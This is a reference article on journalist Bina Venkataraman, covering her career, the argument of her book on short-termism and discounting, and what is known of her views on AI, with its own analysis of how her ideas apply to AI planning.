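# Bina Venkataraman, long-term thinking and artificial intelligence

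## Who is Bina Venkataraman, and what was the job at The Washington Post?

Bina Venkataraman (born 1979) is an American journalist and science-policy specialist. She was The Washington Post's first "columnist of the future" and, until August 2025, its editor-at-large for strategy and innovation. In her book *The Optimist's Telescope* (2019), she asks why people and institutions fail to plan ahead. A columnist on the future matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because much of that debate concerns effects that have not arrived yet, while companies and governments are making the decisions now. AI governance (the laws, official oversight and company rules that direct how people build and use AI) depends partly on what voters and officials outside the field think of those effects, and general newspapers are one place they learn about them. This reference draws on Venkataraman's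 book, talks, interviews and website, and on other people's discussion of her Post columns, without access to the columns themselves.

### From science reporting to the White House

Venkataraman grew up in a small town in Ohio, studied international relations and environmental studies at Brown University, and earned a master's degree in public policy from the Harvard Kennedy School in 2008. She began as a reporter. According to *Bina Venkataraman*, an Aspen Ideas speaker biography that predates her editing career, she covered science, the environment and public health for The New York Times, The Christian Science Monitor and The Boston Globe.

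In 2010 she moved into policy as director of global policy initiatives at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre of Harvard and MIT. She held that job until 2019, with a break for government service. The Broad's founding director, the geneticist Eric Lander, also led the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), as a former head of the Food and Drug Administration recalled in the White House's *Scientists, Academics, Key Policymakers Applaud Dr. Lander's Senate Confirmation* (2021). Venkataraman was Lander's senior adviser at PCAST during Barack Obama's first term, and their connection through the Broad probably explains how a former science reporter got that role.

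The council is a panel of scientists who, according to the White House's *PCAST Members*, advise the president where good policy depends on understanding science and technology. Venkataraman co-wrote council reports on school science and mathematics teaching (2010), advanced manufacturing (2011) and the development and evaluation of new drugs (2012). She also advised on the response to the Ebola epidemic and patients' access to cancer therapies, according to her biography for the SXSW festival, *Bina Venkataraman*. The large Ebola epidemic of the Obama years broke out in 2014, so she must have done some of this advising after his first term, although Aspen Ideas places it within that term.

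The council work was practice in turning what specialists know about a technology or a disease into advice that a government can use in time. That experience is relevant here, although none of the council topics in these biographies is AI.

The climate job was even closer to the theme of her later writing. From 2013 to 2015, Venkataraman took leave from the Broad to serve as senior adviser for climate change innovation in the Executive Office of the President. She brought communities, companies and government agencies together to prepare for heat waves, droughts and coastal storms. This work was a form of foresight, which means judging what may happen later and acting on that judgement now. It is politically awkward because a town has to pay for its defences before the storm that justifies them.

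Venkataraman also taught alongside this work. *About Bina*, the career summary on her website, dates her teaching in MIT's program on science, technology, and society to 2011. The field studies how politics, institutions and habits shape a technology, and how the technology changes them. She has also taught at the Harvard Kennedy School. Of her work before 2019, the MIT teaching is probably the most relevant to current questions about AI, though a course title is weak evidence of her views.

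### Running the opinion pages of The Boston Globe

In September 2019, a month after *The Optimist's Telescope* came out, The Boston Globe announced that Venkataraman would become its next editorial page editor that November. Mohl reported in *Bina Venkataraman*, for the Massachusetts news site CommonWealth Beacon, that the appointment ended a search of more than a year.

In *The Boston Globe makes an unconventional hire to run its opinion pages*, a post on a journalism blog, Kennedy (2019) explained that the Globe's editorial page editor reports directly to the publisher and the managing director, as the editor of the news side does. The editorial page editor was also responsible for Ideas, the paper's Sunday section of longer essays. Kennedy thought Venkataraman an unconventional choice because she was a science journalist, and such jobs usually go to people who know politics and its power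 brokers well. He expected the pages to become more science-based, particularly on climate change. Mohl was less surprised, and thought her "a perfect fit for the Globe's lefty editorial page".

Kennedy's forecast came partly true. In December 2021 Venkataraman sent staff a memo on the year's work. Kennedy obtained and published the memo, which appears with later coverage of the Globe in *A New York Times editor will take charge of the Globe's opinion section* (Kennedy, 2022). Her highlights included an editorial series called *Future-proofing the Presidency*, a run of op-eds on longevity produced with MIT's AgeLab, expert commentary on the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow, and features on artificial intelligence and the future of work. The rest of the memo covered typical work for a city paper's opinion section, including mayoral endorsements, housing, voting rights and a new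 newsletter. Venkataraman was listing her own section's successes, and her statement that the presidency series influenced proposed reforms in Congress is her own assessment.

Less than two weeks after the memo, she announced that she would step down the following month, January 2022 (Ahmed, 2021, *Venkataraman to step down as editorial page editor of The Boston Globe*). She stayed with the paper as an editor-at-large, writing and advising The Emancipator, a racial-justice publication that the Globe was starting with Boston University.

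### Whose opinion is it?

Venkataraman has written opinion pieces, overseen the publication of other people's, and run the editorial board that decides a newspaper's official opinion. Only the pieces she wrote herself are good evidence of her views.

An editorial usually carries no writer's name. It states the position of the editorial board, a group of editors and writers, on behalf of the newspaper. Venkataraman led the Globe's board when it condemned President Trump's handling of the coronavirus in March 2020. She presumably agreed, but the editorial shows only what the board was willing to publish.

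A signed column represents only its author's view, so a columnist can contradict the editorial board in the same newspaper. This happened to Venkataraman in August 2020. The Globe's board had endorsed Jake Auchincloss in a congressional primary, and Shirley Leung, a business columnist who had been interim editorial page editor before Venkataraman arrived, wrote a column backing one of his opponents, Jesse Mermell. Kennedy, in *Making endorsements relevant in the digital age*, called the column "a direct shot at the editorial board". A day later he added that Venkataraman had tweeted that the endorsement stood.

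The argument in an edited piece, such as an op-ed by an outside contributor, belongs to the writer. The editor may commission, question and cut the piece, and shares responsibility for the decision to print it. In 2020 The New York Times ran an op-ed in which Senator Tom Cotton argued for using military force against violent protesters. The opinion was Cotton's, but the paper's editorial page editor, James Bennet, left after it emerged that he had failed to read the piece before publication. Kennedy recounts that James Dao, whom the Globe later hired to succeed Venkataraman, had a role in the decision to publish.

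The AI features in the 2021 memo belong in this last group at most. They ran in a section that Venkataraman oversaw, and she was pleased enough with them to list them. She did not name their writers, summarise their arguments or claim to have edited them. The features are a sign that she thought AI worth covering well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made it a daily news subject, but they do not show what her opinion of it was.

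### The two jobs at The Washington Post

The Post first hired Venkataraman as a columnist, based in Washington, "to write about the future". *WaPo Opinion makes three editorial hires* (Ahmed, 2022) reports that David Shipley, who ran the paper's opinion section, announced her appointment in December 2022. He also announced the hiring of two editors, Amanda Katz, a former editor of the Globe's Ideas section, and Damir Marusic, from the Atlantic Council think tank. After two years of answering for a board's positions, Venkataraman would again be publishing under her own name. Aspen Ideas lists her as an op-ed columnist for the Globe before she became its editorial page editor.

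Most columnists cover a subject, such as the economy or foreign affairs, but Venkataraman covered the future, which can include almost any subject, not just technology. In November 2023, when the National Press Foundation introduced her as the writer of "a column on the future" for the Post, she was briefing its journalism fellows on newborn screening, the testing of babies for diseases soon after birth. Although the briefing was not a column, it fits a career in which medicine and climate came up at least as often as computing, and it is a reason not to assume that AI dominated her work at the paper.

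Her second title was editor-at-large for strategy and innovation. In *About Bina*, Venkataraman describes herself as the first person to hold it on the Post's masthead, the published list of a newspaper's senior staff. An editor-at-large is normally a senior figure with no daily department to run, and the duties vary widely by newspaper. At the Globe, the same title had meant writing and advising a new publication. At the Post, the words "strategy and innovation" suggest that the job concerned what the newspaper offers readers, in which formats, and how it adapts as their habits change. Her biographies give the title but don't describe specific projects or decisions.

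She held both jobs for a time. Wellesley College's *Bina Venkataraman*, a biography from those years, lists both as current. It is less clear when the second job began. The National Press Foundation's introduction mentions only the column, which suggests that the second job began after November 2023, but short biographies often omit details.

Venkataraman was an innovation editor at the Post in 2024, but another editor was in charge of its AI work. Roush (2024), in *Washington Post taps Connelly as senior editor for AI strategy and innovation*, reported that February that Phoebe Connelly would lead the paper's use of generative AI, the kind of system that produces text and images on request. Connelly came from a team that had held the Post's first AI hackathon in March 2023 and had tried out article summaries and chatbots. Her title and Venkataraman's are nearly the same, so their roles are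 easy to confuse. Venkataraman may well have had a say in how the Post used AI, but her title does not show that she did.

### Leaving the Post, and the work since

In *About Bina*, Venkataraman describes the job of editor-at-large as "a role she held until August 2025." She gives no separate end date for her column, which had presumably stopped by then too. The Pulitzer Center's *Bina Venkataraman*, a guest speaker's biography, gives the same month, but its wording is so close to hers that it is hardly independent confirmation. The Shorenstein Center's *Bina Venkataraman*, from the Harvard research centre on media and politics, also puts both Post jobs in the past. Some online biographies still describe her as working at the Post, but they are out of date.

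She left at a bad time for the newspaper. Axios' *Washington Post talent exodus fuels speculation about its future* (31 July 2025) described dozens of journalists taking buyouts, which are payments for leaving voluntarily. The chief executive, Will Lewis, had encouraged staff who did not "feel aligned with the company's plan" to consider the offer. The opinion section lost Jonathan Capehart, Philip Bump and Catherine Rampell, among others. Shipley, who had announced Venkataraman's hiring, had already resigned in response to changes in editorial policy. The Axios report does not mention Venkataraman, and her website gives the month she left but no reason. She may have taken a buyout, objected to the new direction, or found a job she preferred.

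Her current job is the most direct connection between her career and AI. Venkataraman is Chief Investment Impact & Strategy Officer of a philanthropic fund, which she does not name. By her description, it invests around the world in "an information ecosystem that serves the public interest in the age of AI". "Information ecosystem" here means roughly everything people use to find things out, from newsrooms to search engines and chatbots. She also teaches courses for the Pulitzer Center, a journalism organisation. According to the Shorenstein Center, editors from around the world learn in these courses to cover AI "from an accountability perspective", which in journalism usually means investigating who built or bought a system, whom it affects, and who is responsible when it does harm.

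## Why does Venkataraman think people and institutions fail to plan ahead?

Venkataraman blames short-termism mostly on the conditions in which people make decisions. Short-termism means giving immediate results more weight than later ones, in ways that harm oneself or others. She accepts that human nature plays some part, but thinks companies, schools and governments make the problem much worse than it needs to be. She set out the argument in *The Optimist's Telescope* and in a TED talk the same year, *The power to think ahead in a reckless age*. Later versions include *Long-Term Thinking in a Distracted World* (2020), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes very long-term thinking.

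The book's title comes from the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou, who in 1920 compared people's view of the future to looking through a defective telescope, according to the management blog LeadershipNow (2019). Venkataraman is optimistic because she thinks people can repair the telescope. At an MIT seminar for science journalists, reported by Knight Science Journalism (2019), she defined optimism as having choices, and she doesn't think progress is inevitable.

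### Having a forecast and acting on it

Venkataraman writes that "a good forecast, it turns out, is not the same as good foresight", a line quoted in the Kirkus review of her book. She seems to have learned this in her White House climate job. While at the Post, she told the podcast host Annie Duke that she had started that job "a bit naively", thinking that communities and companies mainly needed better data. The administration released the data, and she worked on tools such as maps of how a flood zone would shift over 15 years. But the people looking at the maps still had elections to win or quarterly earnings to report. Homeowners also put off raising their houses on stilts, even though it costs far less than rebuilding after a flood.

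Venkataraman's main example in the TED talk is the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Health officials had early warnings and tools that predicted how the disease might spread. They did not act in time, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. She says the officials did not act sooner because they "failed to fathom" that the spread would really happen.

The Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 was a different kind of failure because the forecast itself was poor. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had a detailed risk model, but its data did not go back far enough to include a once-in-a-thousand-years tsunami. A 14-metre wave came over a 10-metre seawall and flooded the backup generators, according to Long Now Boston's *Long-Term Thinking—a Short-Term Priority* (2020), a summary of a talk Venkataraman gave that March. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's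 epicentre and survived. In the 1960s one of its engineers, Yanosuke Hirai, had fought to build it higher up, further from the sea and behind a taller wall. He knew that a tsunami had flooded his hometown shrine in the year 869.

Venkataraman argued that a model is only as good as the data and assumptions people put into it, and that someone has to judge whether those are adequate. She told Duke that she was not recommending an old man's memory over a data-driven model.

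### Measures, rewards and imagination

In her TED talk, Venkataraman names three mistakes that impair foresight. The first is measuring the wrong things. Quarterly profit is a poor guide to whether a company will be inventive in ten years, as are test scores to a child's curiosity. The clearest case in the book is the collapse of microfinance, the business of making very small loans to poor people, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. According to *The Optimist's Telescope: Review* (Rosenthal, 2019), the lenders tracked the number of new loans and the low default rate, which both looked excellent, but did not notice that borrowers were taking out new loans to pay off old ones.

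The second mistake is rewarding the wrong things. Leaders get credit for cleaning up after disasters but have nothing to show for preventing them. Companies make the same mistake with executives. Venkataraman cites the economist John Graham, who found that shareholders lose more money to decisions that legally raise near-term profits at the company's long-term expense than to corporate fraud.

The third mistake is a failure of imagination. Venkataraman told Duke that people can smell the doughnut on the counter but have to imagine their future health. They also tend to regard their future selves as strangers. When they do think ahead, they try to predict exactly what will happen and spend little time on the range of things that could happen. Venkataraman includes herself in this. She told the Boston broadcaster GBH (2019) that she once hiked without tick repellent in an area where she knew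 Lyme disease was common, and then ignored a rash on her leg. Eight months later her knee had swollen to the size of a grapefruit.

Scarcity makes all three mistakes more likely. A family short of money concentrates on this week's bills, and a doctor short of time finds it quicker to write an antibiotic prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one. The resulting drug-resistant bacteria appear later and mostly harm other people.

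Why not simply conclude that people are short-sighted by nature? Venkataraman's answer relies on the marshmallow test, in which an experimenter offers a small child one treat now or two for waiting. Psychologists once took the result as a measure of the child's willpower. She points to later versions in which the circumstances mattered a great deal:

- Toddlers from relatively poor nomadic families in Cameroon waited for a second local treat much more often than German and American toddlers did.
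- Children waited more often when the experimenters told them that everyone wearing the same colour of shirt was waiting.
- Children waited less when the adult had already broken a promise, for instance by failing to bring art supplies.

The last result is probably the most useful. A child who eats the marshmallow right away because the adult is unreliable is being sensible, and so, perhaps, is a voter who doubts that a government will deliver a benefit in 20 years. These experiments are decent evidence that patience depends on circumstances. But toddlers are very different from corporations, so the experiments are weak evidence about which circumstances would make a board of directors patient.

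### Remedies for individuals, organisations and societies

The book's three parts cover individuals and families, businesses and organisations, and communities and society. The book ends with five recommendations, which Rosenthal lists: judge progress by more than short-term results, practise picturing a range of futures, give long-term choices immediate rewards, remove the cues that encourage impulsive decisions, and push for institutions that plan ahead.

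For individuals, one remedy is to make the future easier to picture. The researcher Hal Hershfield had college students interact with virtual-reality avatars of themselves in old age, and afterwards they were willing to save more for retirement. The experiment measured willingness to save, which is weaker evidence than actual savings. A cheaper way to picture the future is to write a letter to a child or to one's future self, to be opened in 50 years.

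Another remedy for individuals is to decide in advance how to handle temptation. Venkataraman watched professional poker players at a Las Vegas tournament, some of whom had planned what to do if, say, a rival tempted them to play rashly. In *Short-Term Decision Making Is Destroying Us. Here's How to Truly Plan Ahead*, an interview by Francis for the parenting site Fatherly, she connects this with the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's research on "if, then" plans, which she says often help people stick to long-term goals.

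The best-tested individual remedy is to attach an immediate reward to saving. Britain's Premium Bonds, launched in 1956, pay a lower guaranteed return than comparable government bonds but give holders a chance of a cash prize every month. By Venkataraman's figures, between 22 and 40 percent of UK citizens have held them at any one time. She also cites research by Peter Tufano, who found that people typically put money into such schemes that they would otherwise have gambled, not saved elsewhere. This matters because a scheme that only moved existing savings would not help people save more.

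For organisations, she recommends changing what people compare themselves with. In the UK, researchers identified doctors who were prescribing antibiotics inappropriately, and prominent British leaders sent them letters saying that they were doing worse than their peers. Their prescribing improved. Her longer example is from farming, where most grain crops are annuals that farmers replant every year, and the ploughing strips away topsoil. Wes Jackson, a Kansas farmer, worked with scientists to breed perennial grains, whose deep roots hold the soil in place. Farmers had no reason to risk an unknown crop, so researchers found buyers who would pay a premium for it. Only twenty farmers planted it, which is the example's obvious weakness.

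Venkataraman offers investors the example of Eagle Capital Management, which stuck to its long-term strategy through five poor years in the 1990s and made up the losses in two. She reports that it earned an average of more than 13 percent a year between 1998 and 2018. Rosenthal points out that Eagle did so well because most of its competitors followed different strategies. If every investor had been as patient, Eagle's returns would have been ordinary, although the financial system might have been safer.

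Her strongest example at the level of societies is the red snapper fishery in the Gulf of Mexico. Regulators had limited fishing days and the total catch, so crews raced each other, dumped immature fish and landed the whole quota at once, which crashed the price. In the mid-2000s, with the fishery close to collapse, the industry moved to catch shares, under which each business owns a percentage of the permitted catch. A share becomes more valuable as the stock grows, and a crew gains nothing by racing. The fishery recovered faster than experts had predicted, according to Long Now Boston.

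Collective memory is a less reliable remedy. Hundreds of stone markers in Japan commemorate past tsunamis, but Venkataraman found only two that people heeded centuries later, both in small villages where families and schools had passed down the story. Memory can also mislead. The organisers of the 1972 Munich Olympics wanted to erase the militaristic image of Hitler's 1936 games, and they dismissed a security adviser's written scenario of a terrorist attack on the athletes' compound. A very similar attack took place that September. A lack of vivid detail can hardly explain the failure, since the adviser had supplied the detail and the organisers did not want to hear it.

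### The great-grandfather's instrument

Venkataraman's most personal idea is the shared heirloom. On a visit to her grandmother in South India in 2012, she received a dilruba, a stringed instrument inlaid with pearls. A craftsman had made it more than a century earlier for her great-grandfather, a music and art critic, who protected it by giving it to her grandmother when the family was pawning its belongings. Venkataraman says the dilruba is in her home but doesn't really belong to her, and that it makes her feel like "both a descendant and an ancestor".

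Venkataraman has her heirloom because people who are now dead chose to keep it, and she is now an ancestor herself, with people she will never meet depending on what she keeps. She asks audiences to think of themselves as ancestors "to all humanity", not just to their own children, and to treat aquifers, oceans and national parks as heirlooms too. Her example is a group of lobster fishermen on Mexico's Pacific coast who have protected their catch for nearly a century by measuring what they take and leaving the breeding lobsters in the sea.

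An heirloom needs people who still care about it. Venkataraman made this point in Boston when she said that politicians will protect the Grand Canyon for as long as the public reveres it, and perhaps no longer. The atmosphere has no small or close-knit community looking after it, and she acknowledges in the book that the examples that work best tend to involve such communities.

### One baby today or a million deaths in a century

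In 2019, Venkataraman and WIRED's Nicholas Thompson compared saving one baby today with preventing a million deaths a century from now. Most people would probably say the million matter more. Standard economic methods can give the opposite answer, depending on the discount rate, the percentage by which the value of a future benefit or harm is reduced for each year of delay.

The present weight is N/(1 + r)^t, where N is the number of deaths, r is the discount rate as a decimal, and t is the number of years. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from the conversation.

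| Discount rate | Present weight of a million deaths in 100 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 370,000 |
| 3% | about 52,000 |
| 5% | about 7,600 |
| 10% | about 73 |
| 14.8% | about 1 |

Anyone who discounts lives at 15 percent a year should therefore save the baby. Few people would defend that rate for lives, but even 5 percent has strange implications over longer periods. The forum essay *Chasing Infinities* calculates that at 5 percent, ten lives today count for as much as about 393 billion lives in 500 years, nearly fifty times the world's present population. Its author finds this hard to accept.

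There are good reasons to discount some things. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the debate, much of which concerns the Ramsey equation for the discount rate, r = δ + ηg. Here δ is pure time preference, the rate at which later welfare is given less weight simply because it comes later. The rate at which people get richer is g, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they do. If δ is 1 percent, η is 1 and g is 2 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent. The term ηg makes sense for money, since a hundred dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. It is much harder to apply to deaths, because a child's death is no smaller a loss when people are richer. Much of the moral disagreement is therefore about δ.

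Rosenthal objects to using the method at all for preventing disasters. He argues that it undervalues human life and underestimates the danger, because nobody can list every risk in advance. Venkataraman is milder, telling Duke that people discount the future "to some degree rationally", and she didn't suggest a correct rate. But her idea of heirlooms suggests another way to decide. Someone who regards an aquifer as irreplaceable, and as held in trust for others, has a reason to protect it that doesn't shrink by 5 percent a year. That reasoning doesn't help when two irreplaceable things conflict, as in the example of the baby and the million.

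### Can better habits overcome bad incentives?

Several reviewers liked Venkataraman's examples but doubted that they add up to a solution. Rosenthal, an engineer who works on digital preservation and is quoted in the book, thinks the remedies don't scale. Doctors over-prescribe antibiotics less when colleagues go over each suspect prescription with them, but even hospitals with dedicated teams lack the staff to do this everywhere all year. He also doubts that anyone could have introduced catch shares before the snapper fishery was facing extinction. This is a serious problem for a book about foresight, because a remedy that people accept only when disaster is close doesn't help them plan ahead.

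He also objects to her premise that people often have information about the future but lack the judgement to use it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades and a great deal of money confusing the public about what their products do. Where that happens, imagination exercises don't address the main obstacle.

In a Goodreads review, Alexander (2020) found plenty of useful advice in the book but thought that Venkataraman wanted to improve institutions without upsetting them, and that she gave too little attention to the state's power to compel people to plan. He suggests that politics may be a large part of what makes foresight so hard.

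Some of the book's own cases support him. Venkataraman reports that World Health Organization leaders knew how dangerous Ebola was months before they declared a global emergency, and held back partly for fear of damaging the affected countries' economies. This fits badly with her TED talk, which says officials could not imagine the epidemic. She also writes that Smith Dharmasaroja, Thailand's chief meteorologist, called for tsunami warning sirens in 1998. His superiors may have failed to imagine the disaster, but they also argued that sirens might scare off tourists, and the government replaced him. Six years later, the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people across the region.

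Roe (2022) challenges the business part of her diagnosis more directly, arguing in *Missing the Target* that blaming the stock market's short-termism overlooks the real causes of environmental damage, falling investment and cuts to research. The argument is worth taking seriously for environmental damage at least, because a company could plan a hundred years ahead and still pollute if the damage fell on other people. Longer horizons mainly help prevent harms that the decision-maker would eventually suffer.

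Venkataraman has a partial reply to this, since she does not rely on habits of mind alone. Her best cases, the catch shares and the Premium Bonds, work by changing what people gain from patience. In an interview for The European's *Shape the things to come*, she said that nudges (small changes in how people see a choice) sometimes cannot overcome short-sightedness, and that "laws and regulations work better" in those cases. In the TED talk she also praised states that have freed their elections from the immediate interests of campaign donors.

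Venkataraman gives one good example of a community beating a powerful short-term interest. Developers in Richland County, South Carolina, lobbied hard to build what they billed as a billion-dollar "city within a city" on a floodplain that filled with water when it rained. Residents organised, local leaders backed them, and they used laws that protect communities planning for such risks. The development was never built. The residents' foresight mattered, but so did having those laws already in place.

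Her argument is weakest on how to get such laws passed where they don't exist. In Boston she said that politics follows culture, and that social movements can reach a tipping point nobody can predict. She has mentioned that members of the civil rights movement could not know they would succeed. That is a fair reason not to despair, but it gives reformers little idea of what to do about a well-funded industry that profits from delay.

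## What is known of Venkataraman's views on AI?

The available sources record little of what Venkataraman thinks about AI. The best evidence is two quotations and a talk description published by the agency that books her speeches. She also discussed technology on stage at three events in 2024 and 2025, mostly as the interviewer. Together, these sources show fairly clearly that she thinks organisations should plan for AI over the long term instead of adopting it for quick savings. It is unclear what she thinks governments should do about AI.

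### Which risks matter to her?

Venkataraman's page at Stern Strategy Group, her speakers' bureau, has two undated quotations from her on AI. The page was last modified in February 2026. In one quotation, she says leaders should think about how and when to use AI so that it "complements, rather than impairs, human judgment". In the other, she wants people to imagine different scenarios for society and plan for the various ways AI might develop, "so that neither we nor what we care about becomes obsolete".

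Her worries about bad judgement and obsolescence are both broad. Judgement could get worse because people stop checking a system's answers, or because they never get the practice they would need to check them, and she doesn't explain which she means. "Obsolete" might refer to jobs and skills, or to something much larger.

The bureau also offers a talk called *How to Avoid the Trap of Short-Term Thinking on AI*. According to its description, business leaders should resist strategies based on the immediate cost-cutting uses of AI, because "reactive and impulsive adoption" can turn out badly. The description gives no example. The bureau presumably wrote it to sell the talk to companies, so it is better evidence of her subject than of her exact opinion. Still, this advice fits the book closely. Savings on salaries are easy to measure and arrive this year, which makes them the kind of result Venkataraman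 thinks organisations overvalue.

The bureau lists the subjects of her writing on AI but none of her arguments. It says she has written and spoken "extensively" about what AI means for treating disease and finding new sources of energy, and about how it affects how people live, work and age, and what happens after they die. The first two subjects sound more like hopes than fears. The bureau doesn't distinguish her Post columns from her talks.

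The bureau's list omits catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons made with AI's help or systems that people can no longer control. This is poor evidence that Venkataraman considers them unimportant, because a bureau selling speeches to companies has little reason to advertise such topics.

### What does she think governments should do?

The available sources don't include Venkataraman's views on whether governments should license AI developers, require safety tests, make companies liable for harm, or leave the technology alone for now. She has interviewed heads of government agencies about AI, but the published descriptions of those interviews cover only the topics and guests.

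The first interview was on 21 March 2024, at a technology summit at the Post's headquarters. Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events business, had Venkataraman open the main programme with an interview with Stefanie Tompkins, director of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency (Washington Post Live, 2024). Tompkins discussed the agency's history, the impact of AI on society and the future of military technology, according to the summary of the recording, *DARPA Director Stefanie Tompkins and Open AI's Anna Makanju on the future* (Washington Post Live, 2024).

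On 13 June 2024 she returned for a second summit, this one entirely about AI. She interviewed Renee Wegrzyn, director of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, and Regina Barzilay, a professor of AI and health at MIT. The Washington Post Live (2024) agenda listed a discussion of how AI could help diagnose illness and personalise treatment, and of the difficulties of using it in practice. Venkataraman's background at the Broad Institute made her an obvious choice for the session.

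Other journalists covered regulation at both summits. In March, Leigh Ann Caldwell interviewed Senators Mark Warner and Todd Young about efforts in Congress to regulate AI, and Cat Zakrzewski interviewed Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, who also talked about regulation. In June, the columnist David Ignatius interviewed Jen Easterly, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who had called for stronger guardrails on AI. The June programme lists Josh Tyrangiel as the Post's "Artificial Intelligence Columnist", so a Post column about AI from that period may not be Venkataraman's.

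A third event came closer to AI governance. In January 2025 Venkataraman held a public dialogue at Wellesley College with Nicole Wong, a former US deputy chief technology officer and former senior lawyer at Google and Twitter. Wong now advises technology companies on AI governance, among other things, according to the Albright Institute's *Frontiers of Change*. The dialogue was part of a student programme that ran from 2 to 18 January, according to The Wellesley News.

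The speakers' bureau lists a video with the same title as the dialogue, *Frontiers of Change: Shaping the Next Wave of Innovation and Disruption*, among her appearances. Readers could easily mistake it for a solo speech. The Albright Institute's *2025 Wintersession Highlights* (2025) also mentions separate sessions on AI and security, ethical responsibility and language learning, but their themes don't show what she and Wong said to each other.

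Venkataraman may well favour regulating AI, since the best examples in her book depend on rules and she has said that laws sometimes work better than nudges. But the book doesn't show which AI laws she would support, because people who like regulation in general often oppose a particular law they consider premature or badly designed.

### What does she think companies owe the public?

Venkataraman's documented advice to companies is mostly about their own interests. She wants leaders to use AI in ways that position their organisations "for success". According to the bureau's description of her AI talk, she also recommends putting "human values and talents at the center of AI development". That could imply duties to workers and customers, or just be advice on running a better company.

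The difference matters when a company can profit from harming other people. Suppose a firm replaces its customer service staff with a chatbot that gives wrong answers. If customers leave, the firm has made a short-sighted mistake, and Venkataraman's advice would help it. If customers have nowhere else to go, the firm might keep the savings for decades while customers put up with the errors. Longer-term planning would not change its behaviour, so someone would have to argue that it owes its customers something better.

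The available sources don't show whether Venkataraman makes that argument, or whether she thinks AI companies should publish their safety tests, pay for the harm their products cause, or support workers who lose their jobs. Her courses for editors on AI accountability and the public-interest aim of the fund she works for suggest that she wants companies to answer for harm, but they don't show what specific duties she thinks companies have.

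### Does the argument of *The Optimist's Telescope* apply to AI?

The following analysis is this reference's own, not Venkataraman's. The book can be applied to AI because the rewards often come early and the warnings are easy to put off. A law firm that stops hiring junior lawyers because AI can read the documents saves their salaries at once. Ten years later it may be short of senior lawyers with enough experience to notice when the system is wrong, and no quarterly report along the way would have shown the problem. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a product for more testing loses sales now, and if the tests prevent an accident, nobody will see what they prevented.

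The main reason for doubt is speed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Part of the ten-year gap may come from different definitions, since AI could match every expert some years before it took over all their work.

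Discounting matters much less on either forecast than it does for a harm a century away. If one official discounts future harm at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent, they will disagree by a factor of about 5,000 over how much a harm in 100 years should count today. They will differ by a factor of only 1.4 for a harm in 2030, four years away, and by 3.3 for one in 2040. If one also puts the chance of the harm at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent, that alone is a factor of 20. The argument about AI is therefore likely to be more about probabilities than about the value of the future.

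This is less of a problem for Venkataraman than it might seem, because people can neglect next year as well as next century. Although four years is short in an economist's formula, it is long for a chief executive, who must issue sixteen quarterly reports in that time. Members of the US House of Representatives face two elections by the end of 2030. Some of the book's cases also developed quickly. Health officials, for example, had only months to act on Ebola.

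Harms that begin soon can also last. If AI did the same amount of damage every year for a century, starting after 2030, the two officials' valuations of the total damage would differ by a factor of about nine. Discounting would matter again, though far less than for a harm that begins in 100 years.

Uncertainty is harder to deal with. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, after Patel's date and nine years before Erdil's. Preparing for only one forecast would be risky. The best choice is probably something useful in both cases, even if it's ideal in neither. Venkataraman's advice to practise picturing a range of futures suits this situation well, and she recommends much the same in her quotation about AI scenarios.

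Her other remedies for poor forecasts are harder to apply to AI. The Onagawa engineer had a past tsunami to go by, and a town planning for floods can consult old records and maps of the ground. There is no comparable history of machines that match human experts. People can learn from earlier technologies, but they have to guess which ones are similar enough.

AI also changes while people are still studying it. At the June 2024 summit, in remarks quoted by MIT News, Barzilay said that a new drug can take decades to reach the market, while the AI that people use is visibly changing fast. A hospital that spends three years testing an AI tool could finish after the developer has replaced it. Planning ahead is still worthwhile, but the hospital would have to revise its plan much more often than a town revises the height of its sea wall.

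Competition is probably the most serious difficulty. A developer's managers may understand the risks, care about them, and still release a product early because they expect a rival to. Helping them imagine the future more vividly won't remove that pressure, and might increase it if they imagine losing to the rival.

The closest case in the book is the Gulf red snapper fishery, where regulators could limit the total catch for the whole fleet, and catch shares ended the race between crews. Something similar might work for AI, but no single government has authority over all the leading developers, which are in the United States and China, and there is no accepted equivalent of a safe annual catch.
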